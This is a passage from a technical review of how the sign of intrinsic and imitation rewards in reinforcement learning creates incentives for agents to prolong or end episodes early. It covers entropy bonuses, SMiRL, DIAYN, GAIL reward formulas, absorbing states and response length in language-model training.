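where the sum runs over all future steps. H(A∣s) is the entropy of the agent's next action and H(S′∣s, a) is the entropy of the state that follows, with weights α and β. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets a few conditions. In particular, a less likely path must count for more, and the occupancy of a path must be the sum of the occupancies of its steps.

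In most of their experiments, α is 1 and β is 0. The agent then maximises action entropy alone, which is SAC's objective with the task reward set to zero. If every action has a certain outcome, the value of a state under the best policy satisfies

V*(s) = ln Σₐ exp(γV*(s′))

where s′ is the state that action a leads to.

A dead agent's only action is to stay dead, so the sum has a single term and V* = γV*, which means V* is zero. For a living agent that always has nine actions and cannot starve, V* = ln 9 + γV*, which gives about 220 at γ = 0.99. The entropy of a discrete choice is never negative, so no state can have a lower value than death.

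The value at the end of an episode is usually set to zero by convention, but here it is zero because a dead agent has no actions to choose between. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(γV*(s′)). If one of the nine actions were fatal, the agent would almost never choose it, because its weight would be 1, compared with roughly e²¹⁷ for each of the others.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in a grid of four connected rooms, each five squares by five. Each room has food in one corner. The agent can move in eight directions or stay still, though walls block some moves. It can store up to 100 units of energy, uses one each step, and dies when it has none left.

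The occupancy agent was compared with two other agents over episodes of up to 50,000 steps. One was a random walker. The other received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive, plus a tiny reward for food to break ties between equally good plans. This second agent also took a random action 45 per cent of the time, a rate set so that it would survive as long as the occupancy agent.

The occupancy agent stored energy and travelled through all four rooms. It visited every square, except when each visit to the food restored little energy. The agent with the constant reward spent most of its time near one food source, and the random walker died before covering much of the grid. When the occupancy agent was close to food with only five units of energy left, it went there with almost no random variation. In a further test, it ate more often when it could store less energy, which supports the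 idea that it sought food only to survive.

The comparison separates the incentive to survive from the exploration that a bonus is meant to encourage. The constant reward kept an agent alive but gave it no reason to visit another room. The entropy reward also made survival valuable, and it favoured ways of surviving that kept many actions available.

The agents in the grid knew its rules and calculated their policies from them, so the experiment shows what behaviour the reward favours but gives little evidence of whether an agent would learn it. To test learning, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used SAC to train a simulated four-legged robot with no task reward. The robot died if its torso was too low or too high. It learned to stabilise itself and walk around, and it sometimes jumped or spun. The same incentive kept Yu and colleagues' walker on the ground, but it was useful here because the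 robot had no destination to reach.

### Why relative entropy removes the pull

Some algorithms reward an agent for staying close to a default policy π₀ instead of rewarding randomness directly. The reward is −D(π‖π₀), where D is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It is never negative, so the reward is never positive. If the default policy chooses evenly among the actions available in each state, the reward is

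−D(π‖π₀) = H(A∣s) − ln N(s)

where N(s) is the number of available actions. A living agent that chooses evenly among nine actions receives ln 9 − ln 9 = 0. A dead agent with one action receives 0 − ln 1, which is also 0.

SACZero subtracts the same average everywhere, whereas relative entropy subtracts the highest entropy available in each state. Under relative entropy, the highest possible reward is therefore zero, and the agent can get it anywhere by acting randomly, so being alive is worth no more than being dead. The best policy is a random walk, and when Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated it in the four rooms, the agent died very quickly.

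The agent doesn't seek death either, because it can get the same intrinsic reward of zero while alive. That would change if a task required it to depart from the default policy, because its intrinsic reward would then be negative for as long as it worked on the task.

The result also depends on which actions the default policy includes. Suppose it still assigns equal probabilities to nine actions after death, although only one is possible. A dead agent then receives −ln 9 at every step, or about −220 in total at γ = 0.99, while a living agent can still get zero. This default policy lowers every reward by ln 9 relative to the original entropy reward, including those after death, so the agent prefers survival again. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but find it hard to justify a default policy that includes impossible actions.

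Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects that the occupancy principle implicitly assumes a "survival instinct" in the way it divides the world into actions and states. The equations partly support him. Death has zero value because the modeller gives a dead agent one action with one outcome. If β were positive and the agent's state kept changing randomly after death, death would have a positive value and might no longer be the worst outcome. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues themselves write that their framework implicitly includes a survival instinct, so the dispute is mainly over how much the principle explains without it.

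### Response length in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token counts as an action, and the model ends the episode by producing an end-of-text token. A cap on response length acts as a time limit. If the model receives a reward for the entropy of each token and training sums these rewards, a longer response can earn more simply because it has more tokens.

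Many current experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and normalises their rewards within the group. Like normalising advantages, this preserves the ranking of the responses, so with a bonus of 0.3 per token, a 1,000-token response still ranks above a 500-token one.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes this problem in training on human preferences, where a model can trivially increase the entropy term by writing more. The paper corrects for this by dividing the term by the response's length. Its experiments include this correction, so they don't measure how much longer the responses would have become without it, and the lengthening remains a prediction from the arithmetic.

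The opposite case has been easier to observe. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) shows that if a model is penalised at each token for departing from a teacher model, the summed penalty equals the average penalty times the length, which can favour short responses. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, trained four models with a summed penalty on token entropy and no reward for correct answers. Responses were limited to about 4,000 tokens. The table compares each model before training and at the point in training when it scored highest on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

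| Model | Mean tokens before | Mean tokens at peak accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4,077 | 3,511 | −13.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,092 | 3,344 | −18.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3,931 | 3,903 | −0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2,177 | 1,910 | −12.2% |

All four models wrote less, as expected from the sign of the penalty. For Qwen3-8B, the share of responses that hit the cap fell from 98 to 59 per cent, and accuracy rose from 1 to 34 per cent. Much of that gain probably came from more responses finishing within the cap, because those that didn't counted as failures. With further training, accuracy collapsed.

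These results still don't isolate the effect of the reward's sign. A model can reduce its summed entropy by stopping earlier or by becoming more certain about each token, and the total doesn't show which it did. Choosing the point of highest accuracy also favours shorter responses when unfinished ones count as failures. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues penalised length directly, which shortened Qwen3-8B's responses by 24.9 per cent, somewhat more than the entropy penalty did.

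Averaging the reward over tokens removes the direct effect of response length. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) does this by using the negative of the average token entropy as the reward. If every token has an entropy of 0.3, the reward is −0.3 whether the response has 100 tokens or 1,000, so the negative sign doesn't by itself give the model a reason to stop.

Even so, responses became much shorter when Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a small reasoning model on programming problems with four averaged confidence rewards. Mean length fell from about 7,300 tokens after 10 training steps to between 731 and 1,049 after 100. With a reward for correct programs instead, it was still about 5,300. The formulas suggest that sign was not the cause:

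| Averaged reward | Sign |
|---|---|
| Distance of the token probabilities from an even distribution | Never negative |
| Gap between the two most likely tokens | Never negative |
| Negative token entropy | Never positive |
| Log-probability of the chosen token | Never positive |

All four rewards shortened the responses. Jin and colleagues attribute this to shorter responses having higher confidence scores, regardless of the problem's difficulty. *PEAR* (2025) reports that responses with higher average entropy tended to be longer in several model families. A reward for low average entropy can therefore favour short responses without rewarding brevity directly.

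Confidence rewards can also fail in other ways. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared five rewards that models can calculate without knowing the correct answer. A reward based on probability led to very short responses, while entropy-based rewards led to repetition. Repetition makes the next token easy to predict, so a model can lower its average entropy without ending its response.

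The position of a reward within the response may also matter. In *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025), a bonus for early tokens produced responses averaging 904 tokens, compared with 1,146 for a bonus on later tokens. This fits the idea that a model continues longer when more of the reward lies ahead. But the experiment added the bonus to the advantages, after any calculation of returns, so it doesn't show that expected future rewards made the responses longer.

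Two other studies add entropy to the training objective, much as SACLite does, instead of including it in the reward. *TRE* (2026) found that a mild entropy term helped when responses had to be short but hurt when longer ones were allowed. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) attributes a similar problem to the number of possible tokens. At each position, the entropy term also raises the probability of many irrelevant tokens, and this effect accumulates over a long response. The harm grows with length even though the model gains no future reward by writing more.

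## Negative bonuses and agents that end the episode early

Designers can accidentally give an agent an incentive to end the episode early. Many rewards for being predictable or recognisable are logarithms of probabilities, so they are never positive, and some rewards for imitating an expert are never positive either. Researchers who noticed the problem usually changed the reward or the environment before their main experiments, so there are fewer direct observations of agents ending episodes early than of agents prolonging them.

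### A baseline for skill discovery

In DIAYN, the agent follows a randomly drawn skill z, or way of acting, throughout each episode, and a classifier estimates q(z∣s), the probability of that skill given the state. A reward of log q(z∣s) alone could never be positive. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, therefore subtract a baseline, the log-probability of drawing that skill in the first place:

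r = log q(z∣s) − log p(z)

With ten equally likely skills, log p(z) is about −2.30, so subtracting it adds 2.30 to every reward.

| Probability the classifier gives the true skill | Without the baseline | With the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.00 | −0.69 |
| 10% (chance) | −2.30 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.69 | +1.61 |
| 100% | 0 | +2.30 |

With the baseline, the reward is positive whenever the classifier beats chance. If the classifier always gives the correct skill a probability of 50 per cent and γ is 0.99, the return from continuing forever is about −69 without the baseline and +161 with it. Ending the episode gives zero in both cases. Eysenbach and colleagues write that without the baseline "an optimal agent would end the episode as soon as possible".

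They also justify the baseline in another way. Suppose that episodes never terminate, but every skill eventually leads to the same absorbing state, such as one where all the robot's sensors are broken. The classifier can't tell the skills apart there, so the agent receives log(1/10), or −2.30, at every step from then on, which is worth about −230. A skill that the classifier keeps recognising half the time is worth −69. The difference is 161, which is also the value of continuing when the baseline is included and the end counts as zero. With the baseline, the programmer can therefore restart the episode after a failure and give the agent the same incentives as if it had stayed in the broken state forever.

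With the baseline, the agent has an incentive to survive instead of an incentive to end the episode, and this incentive grows with the number of skills. The highest possible reward per step is 2.30 with ten skills and 3.91 with 50, the number used in some of the experiments. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest leaving the baseline out when the agent should finish quickly, as in mountain car, where an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. The negative reward then penalizes each step.

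Even an accurate classifier can do worse than chance in some states. If one skill briefly passes through states that another usually visits, the classifier will probably guess the wrong skill, and the reward will be negative for those steps. Early in training, an inaccurate classifier could make the reward negative in many states. DIAYN also uses SAC, and the baseline does not change the sign of SAC's entropy reward.

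Eysenbach and colleagues report no experiment without the baseline, so the prediction that the agent would end its episodes at once comes only from the formula. Their results with the baseline show that the sign of the bonus doesn't determine what every skill does. In Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, some skills kept the robot hopping or standing for the whole episode, while others made it fall immediately. Falling at once loses nearly all the reward a skill could have collected, so training had probably converged to a poor solution for those skills.

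### Rewards for familiar states

SMiRL, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, rewards an agent for reaching states like those it has already seen in the current episode. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, set the reward to

r = log p(s)

where p is a model of the states so far, which the algorithm updates at every step. They designed the method for environments that become disorderly on their own, such as a Tetris board that fills with blocks unless someone plays well. Keeping such an environment predictable takes skill, and the agent may acquire that skill without any task reward.

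The reward could favour dying for two reasons. The first is that it is never positive. In a small version of Tetris with 40 squares, the model estimates the probability that each square is full from how often it was full earlier in the episode, and the reward is the log probability of the actual board. Even if the model gave a probability of 0.9 to the actual content of every square, the reward would be 40 × log 0.9, or about −4.2. If losing the game ends the episode, the agent therefore does best to lose quickly.

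The other reason is that the states after death may be predictable. Nothing changes on a game-over screen, and a new game starts much like the last one. If the agent still receives rewards after dying, these states can score higher than ordinary play. They may be surprising at first, but a SMiRL agent can learn to accept more surprise now in exchange for less later. Berseth and colleagues showed this in HauntedHouse, a maze where enemies chase the agent until it reaches a safe room. The doors to the room change position between episodes, and the agent learned to search for them even though this made its early states less predictable. To discover the room, it first needed an extra bonus for visiting new squares. A still screen after death could attract the agent for the same reason as the safe room.

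Early endings did occur in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom in which enemies throw fireballs at the agent. Agents there learned to end the episode as soon as possible. Berseth and colleagues also took steps against a similar strategy in Tetris, which was to stack the pieces quickly into the same tower. The published agents survive partly because of what happens when they fail:

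| Environment | What happens at a death or fall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | The board resets, but the episode and the record of past states continue | No deaths after training |
| VizDoom | Nothing, because "god mode" makes the agent invulnerable | The agent learns to dodge fireballs |
| Humanoid robot on a cliff edge or pedestal | The episode can end early in the main experiments, but has a fixed length in an additional one | Fewer falls in both |
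| Humanoid robot on a treadmill | The same | Fewer falls in the main experiments, but difficult to train with a fixed length |

In Tetris, one episode can contain several lost games, so Berseth and colleagues scored agents by deaths per episode. SMiRL did as well as an agent that received −1 for each death. Agents with RND or another curiosity bonus built increasingly varied block patterns and played worse as training went on. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later found that minimising surprise taught an agent Tetris better than a reward for clearing rows. Because the episode continues after a loss, a surprise-minimising agent can't escape negative rewards by losing. A loss affects its reward only by changing how familiar the following boards are.

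The VizDoom results show that a reward for familiar states can teach an agent to avoid damage. The agent couldn't die because god mode was on, so the experiment didn't test whether it would choose to stay alive.

The reward's sign may not explain the early endings in VizDoom either. The model there is a Gaussian density, so its logarithm can be positive. Berseth and colleagues estimated the entropy of the states that different agents visited, which is the average SMiRL reward with its sign reversed:

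| VizDoom scenario | Entropy, random agent | Entropy, SMiRL agent |
|---|---|---|
| TakeCover | −5.9 | −13.2 |
| DefendTheLine | 19.9 | −23.4 |

In TakeCover, the average reward was positive for both the random agent and the trained one. If it was also positive in the runs that ended early, the agent would have had a reason to survive, because the value after death was zero. In DefendTheLine, the average reward was negative for the random agent and positive for the trained one, so early in training the agent could have had an incentive to end the episode, which then disappeared.

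Berseth and colleagues offer a different explanation, that dying sent the agent back to a similar initial state. This could attract the agent only if its return included rewards from after the death, as a non-episodic return does. They mention the early endings only briefly and report no measurements of them, so the cause is uncertain.

For the humanoid, the reward is

r = −Σ (log σᵢ + (sᵢ − μᵢ)²/2σᵢ²)

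where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation so far of the ith measurement, such as the angle of a joint. On average, a measurement contributes about −log σ − ½, which is positive when σ is below about 0.61. A steady robot can therefore have a reason to stay up, while one that lurches about may have a reason to fall. The formula also leaves out a constant from the Gaussian distribution. Including it would lower the limit to about 0.24, so a robot with σ = 0.4 has a survival incentive under one version and a termination incentive under the other.

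With fixed-length episodes, the robot can't stop the rewards by falling, so their sign no longer matters. It still learned to fall less often on the cliff and the pedestal. Falling off the cliff puts it into highly irregular positions, so the reward for familiar states itself gives it a reason to stay up. On the treadmill, the robot learned to jump forward to stay on for longer in the main experiments, but the algorithm struggled to learn with fixed-length episodes. Ending episodes early may have helped, though the experiment doesn't show how.

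### Concentrated policies and negative entropy

SAC's entropy reward can encourage an agent both to prolong episodes and to end them early within a single training run, because the entropy target that SAC uses to adjust α is often negative for continuous actions. For BipedalWalker, Yu and colleagues set the target to −1.609 per action dimension, which is the entropy of actions spread evenly over a tenth of the range from −1 to 1. The robot has four motors, so the total target is about −6.4, compared with +2.8 for a completely random policy. The entropy reward is therefore positive at first and becomes negative as the policy approaches the target.

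By then, α is usually too small for the negative sign to matter. A fall gives the robot a reward of −100, so at γ = 0.99 falling is better than staying up only if staying up gives less than about −1.01 per step. At the target entropy, α would have to be above 0.16 for that to happen, ignoring any reward for walking.

An incentive to end the episode could do more harm at the start of training, when α is usually large. If the range of actions is narrow, even a random policy has negative entropy, so the agent may end the task early when it would do better to continue. Yu and colleagues describe this case in a footnote but did not test it.

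### A reward that is negative only in theory

The sign of a reward can also differ between a paper's theory and its code. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, introduce C-TeC, which rewards an agent for being in situations whose later outcomes are hard to predict. One network turns the current state and action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a), and another does the same for a later state, ψ(s_f). Training brings the two lists closer together when the later state really followed from the current one and moves them apart when it came from elsewhere. The reward is the distance between them:

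r = ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(s_f)‖

The idealised analysis assumes that the networks capture perfectly how informative the current state and action are about the future. The expected reward is then the negative of the relative entropy between the future states that follow (s, a) and future states in general, so it is never positive and would favour ending an episode. But the reward in the experiments is a distance, which is never negative and would favour continuing. The signs can differ because the training loss doesn't determine where zero lies. The loss only compares the scores of possible future states with one another, so adding the same amount to all the scores for one state and action leaves it unchanged.

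C-TeC's experiments therefore don't test a negative reward. The simulated robots had episodes of 1,000 steps, but Mohamed and colleagues also ran the method in Craftax-Classic and Crafter, survival games in which the agent has to find food and fight off enemies to stay alive. They do not say how their algorithm treats death in these games.

In Craftax-Classic, C-TeC unlocked more achievements than RND, E3B or a prediction-error bonus. None of the four bonuses can be negative, so a difference in sign can't explain the result, but how long they last might contribute. RND and prediction error tend towards zero as the agent covers its environment, while C-TeC's reward does not, so any survival incentive it creates would persist. In Craftax-Classic, C-TeC's reward for each step also sums the distances to later states in the same episode, giving less weight to those further away. A step just before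 the end has fewer later states to count, which gives the agent another small reason to stay alive. These effects follow from the formulas, but the experiments don't isolate them.

### Telling the causes of an early ending apart

An agent may end its episodes early because its bonus is negative, because the state after death is predictable, or because the task has an ordinary cost per step. Suppose that a SMiRL-style agent receives −1.6 per step while alive, which is the log-probability of states with a probability of about 0.2. Death leads to a still screen with a probability of 0.99, or a reward of −0.01 per step if the episode continues. At γ = 0.99, the approximate values are:

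| Setup | Staying alive | Dying |
|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at death | −160 | 0 |
| Episode ends at death, with 2 added to every reward | +40 | 0 |
| Episode continues on the still screen | −160 | −1 |
| Episode continues on the still screen, with 2 added to every reward | +40 | +199 |

If the episode ends at death, adding a constant to the bonus is enough to make the agent prefer survival. If the episode continues on a still screen, the agent prefers death with or without the constant, because the screen is more predictable than play. A fixed episode length therefore removes the effect of the bonus's sign but not the agent's preference for the predictable screen. God mode removes both, since the agent never dies. Resetting the board after death, as in Tetris, makes the agent play another game instead of seeing a still screen.

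An ordinary per-step penalty can make an agent end the episode early without any intrinsic reward. In Yu and colleagues' chain, this penalty makes an agent without an entropy reward go straight to the last node. Researchers can check for this effect by removing the bonus and seeing whether the agent still finishes early.

For language models, the length penalty that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison is a simple per-token penalty. At each model's point of highest accuracy, it had shortened responses more than the summed entropy penalty in three of the four models and slightly less in the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Shorter responses under an entropy penalty are therefore not evidence of any effect beyond that of a simple per-token penalty.

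A step cost is also riskier for a language model than for an agent in the chain, because the model can stop at any token, even if it hasn't solved the problem. In another run, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the length penalty shortened a small model's average response from 11,310 tokens to 8,015, while its accuracy stayed at about 25 per cent. With further training, responses kept getting shorter and accuracy collapsed.

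When the reward is averaged over tokens, responses can get longer or shorter even if the reward's sign stays the same. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model with 3 billion parameters for token probabilities that were far from uniform. This reward is never negative, and the model's answers to mathematics problems got longer. In Jin and colleagues' programming experiments, the same kind of reward made responses much shorter. Jin and colleagues also found that an averaged log-probability reward, which is never positive, could lead to responses of the maximum length under some training settings and about 1,340 tokens under another.

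## Tests of both signs in imitation learning

The experiments so far rarely isolate the effect of a reward's sign. A bonus for novelty and a reward for familiarity can have opposite signs, but they also send the agent to different places. In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. This allows a closer comparison, because a designer can turn the same measurement into a positive or a negative reward.

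In adversarial imitation, a classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that an action in a given state came from the expert. The agent receives no task reward, only a reward calculated from D, so it earns more when its actions look like the expert's. The classifier keeps training on the agent's behaviour as that behaviour changes. The best-known method of this kind is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), and designers usually choose one of three formulas for the reward:

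| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas increase with D, so each gives the higher reward to whichever of two steps looks more like the expert's. They differ in whether an extra step increases the total reward. Their curves also have different shapes, which slightly complicates the comparison. An untrained classifier that outputs 0.5 everywhere removes this complication, because the first two formulas then give constant rewards of 0.69 and −0.69.

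### A loop worth more than the goal

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) uses an environment with three states to show how a positive reward can keep an agent from imitating an expert. The agent moves from s₁ to s₂, where it can either return to s₁ or go on to the goal, which ends the episode. The expert goes straight to the goal, while another path returns to s₁ once before reaching the goal.

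Call the reward for the first move a and the reward for the move into the goal b. The expert never goes back, so a fully trained classifier gives that move D = 0, and −log(1 − D) is zero. The returns are:

- expert's path: a + γb
- path with one loop: a + 0 + γ²a + γ³b

The expert's path is worth more only if a is below b(1 − γ²)/γ. At γ = 0.99, that is about 0.02b, so the first move would have to earn less than about a fiftieth of what the last move earns.

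The classifier's rewards are far from that. The move from s₁ to s₂ makes up half of the moves on both paths, so D is 1/2. The move into the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the looping agent's, so D is 2/3. Kostrikov and colleagues give the resulting rewards as about 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. In natural logarithms they are 0.69 and 1.10, and in either base a is about 63 per cent of b. The looping path is worth 2.44 and the expert's path 1.78.

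The loop would still be worth more even if the agent copied the expert exactly, because D would then be 1/2 for both moves and a would equal b. The agent would therefore have a reason to stop copying the expert.

### What the sign achieves without demonstrations

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how much of GAIL's success came from the sign of its reward by fixing the classifier's output, D, at 0.5 and training an agent on Hopper with the reward −log(1 − D). The agent received 0.69 at every step and no information about the expert. It still scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's score, and did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Hopper's own scoring gives a point for each step the robot stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still would score about the same.

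The same formula failed when the task was to finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. People recorded the demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset and controller. Even with 600 demonstrations, the agent rewarded with −log(1 − D) completely failed to learn the expert's policy.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested both signs on the same tasks, all from MiniGrid. In Empty and DoorKey, only the goal ends the episode before the time limit. The other three tasks also have wrong endings:

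- GoToDoor ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success.
- RedBlueDoors ends when the agent opens the blue door, whether or not it has opened the red one first, as it should.
- DistShift ends at the goal or when the agent touches lava.

The table shows the share of test episodes that succeeded, with 20 episodes from each of three training runs. The absorbing-state method is a fix by Kostrikov and colleagues, described below.

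| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant +0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.65 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Absorbing-state method | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The two constant rewards differ only in sign, yet in Empty one led to complete failure and the other to complete success. With −log(1 − D), episodes ran to the time limit in all five tasks, and 1,000 expert episodes hardly helped.

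A constant negative reward makes the agent seek the nearest ending, whether or not it completes the task. In GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues report that the agent went to the closest door, which was red about a quarter of the time. Their text gives a success rate of 0.25, but their table gives 0.38. In RedBlueDoors the agent never succeeded, as one would expect if it opened the blue door without opening the red one.

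Training the classifier overcame most of this. In GoToDoor, log D still produced shorter episodes and a lower success rate (0.93 against 0.97) than the two-signed formula, which Jena and colleagues take as a sign of a termination incentive. But that difference in success rate is about two episodes in 60, so the evidence from that task is weak. The gap in DistShift, about seven episodes, is more convincing.

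### A pair of diagnostic tasks

An algorithm with a built-in incentive to survive will look good on any benchmark where survival is the task. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic environments, therefore includes two tasks that differ only in the sign of the true reward. In both, the agent can alternate between two states for up to ten steps or move from the second state to a third, which ends the episode. Every state gives +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the expert keeps alternating, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the expert ends the episode as soon as it can.

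An algorithm that always favours survival passes only the first task, and one that always favours ending the episode passes only the second. An algorithm should pass both only if it has learned something from the demonstrations.

Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. A researcher who tested only one implementation on one task could have concluded that GAIL works perfectly or that it doesn't work at all.

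They also tested a program that learns rewards from comparisons between segments of behaviour. Its results ranged from expert level to random. It compared only segments of equal length, so the data couldn't determine the reward's sign, as described earlier for rewards learned from preferences. The learned reward stayed at its random starting values, which sometimes happened to have the right sign.

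### Learning what the end is worth

Kostrikov and colleagues trace both incentives to the zero that the algorithm assigns to everything after the end. Their repair is to learn that value. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, describe the procedure, which changes the recorded episodes of both the expert and the agent:

1. Replace each terminal step with an ordinary step into a special absorbing state, marked by an extra bit in the observation.
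2. Add a step from the absorbing state to itself.
3. Train the classifier on these steps along with the rest, and let the agent's value estimates continue through them.

The return at the end of an episode is then the last reward plus the discounted sum of the absorbing state's rewards. Suppose the agent and the expert reach the goal equally often, so that D is 0.5 in the absorbing state. With −log(1 − D) and γ = 0.99, that state gives 0.69 per step, or about 69 in total, the same as the agent would get by staying in the episode forever at 0.69 per step. The agent therefore no longer loses future rewards by finishing. If only the agent's episodes end, as when a robot falls and the expert never does, D in the absorbing state drops towards zero. With log D, falling then brings a large penalty instead of an escape from further negative rewards. At D = 0.01, the absorbing state gives −4.6 per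 step, or about −460 in total.

With this change, Kostrikov and colleagues' agent quickly learned both robot-arm tasks. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents in a broader study. In five of their ten tasks, good behaviour makes episodes longer. Without the absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas on those five. Adding the absorbing state removed this advantage, which suggests that much of the earlier success had come from the sign of the reward and not from imitation.

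The repair requires changes to the environment or to the recorded data, and the algorithm has one more reward to learn. In the grid tasks, Jena and colleagues found that their version learned more slowly than the other methods. The repair also leads every ending to the same absorbing state, so opening the wrong door is followed by the same future rewards as opening the right one. The classifier can still lower the reward for the step that opens the wrong door, but with −log(1 − D) that reward can't fall below zero, a loss of 0.69 compared with a future worth 69. This may explain the success rate of 0.26 in GoToDoor, which is close to that of choosing doors at random. However, Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of the method around a different learning algorithm, so the original might have done better.

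The value of the absorbing state can also be hard to estimate. Because its reward is the same at every step, a program could calculate the total directly as γr/(1 − γ), but Kostrikov and colleagues found this much less stable than bootstrapping. In *RAPID* (2025), a system for flying drones at high speed, however, bootstrapping through absorbing states often caused instability in tasks where goals and collisions frequently end the episode. *LS-IQ* (2023) reports that an earlier imitation method, which assumed the value was zero, did not reach the goal consistently.

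According to the documentation of imitation, an open-source library of these algorithms, the termination rule carries information about what its designer wanted. A program can solve MountainCar or CartPole, two standard control problems, by learning "a single bit: the sign of the reward". Even a perfectly implemented absorbing state leaves this information in place and only lets every algorithm use it equally well. The documentation therefore recommends episodes of fixed length, and by default the library will not train GAIL on any others.

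### Rewards of both signs

The formula log D − log(1 − D) needs no change to the environment. Jena and colleagues argue for it with an idealised classifier that gives a reward of R for an expert action and −R for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and collect R, or alternate between wrong and right actions forever for a return of −R/(1 + γ), so finishing is always better. If wrong actions earned zero instead, as they do under a positive formula, alternating would be better for any γ above about 0.62.

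This argument assumes that one right action undoes each wrong one. Suppose instead that a wrong action sets the agent back two steps. Each loop then gives a reward of −R and then two rewards of R, so at γ = 0.99 looping forever is worth about 33R, compared with R for finishing. This is a gap in the proof, but it doesn't mean the method would fail in practice, because a real classifier might lower the rewards along the loop as the agent repeated it.

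A more practical difficulty arises at the start of training. An untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so D is low and nearly all the rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that agents then commonly end the episode early instead of learning to imitate. Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, found results that fit this explanation. They compared eight formulas on six simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that 1 is roughly expert level:

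| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

The formulas did about equally well on HalfCheetah and Reacher, where the robot can't end the episode early. On the four tasks where it can, only the positive formula worked reliably. In those four tasks, staying upright is most of what the robot has to learn first, so a survival incentive would help. The results are therefore limited evidence for Wang and Li's suggestion that survival incentives may be less of a problem than others have claimed. The choice of learning algorithm also mattered, since the two-signed formula worked well on BipedalWalker with a different algorithm. A positive sign was not enough by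 itself, since a reward of e^D, which is never below 1, failed on Ant.

More recent results follow the same pattern. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) found that log D and the two-signed formula both did poorly on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They think this is likely because mostly negative rewards encouraged the agent to end games early. On robot tasks that always last 1,000 steps, the two-signed formula did slightly better than −log(1 − D).

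### How far this carries over to curiosity

The results with an untrained classifier apply directly to curiosity, because a constant reward has the same effect whether it comes from a classifier or a novelty measure. The results with trained classifiers apply less directly. Under the one-signed formulas, an agent that copies the expert perfectly still receives 0.69 or −0.69 at every step, so the incentive lasts as long as training does, whereas most novelty bonuses shrink. Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2025) explain in *Noise-Guided Transport* that RND's bonus shrinks because training reduces the network's error on the data it has seen, though not necessarily elsewhere.

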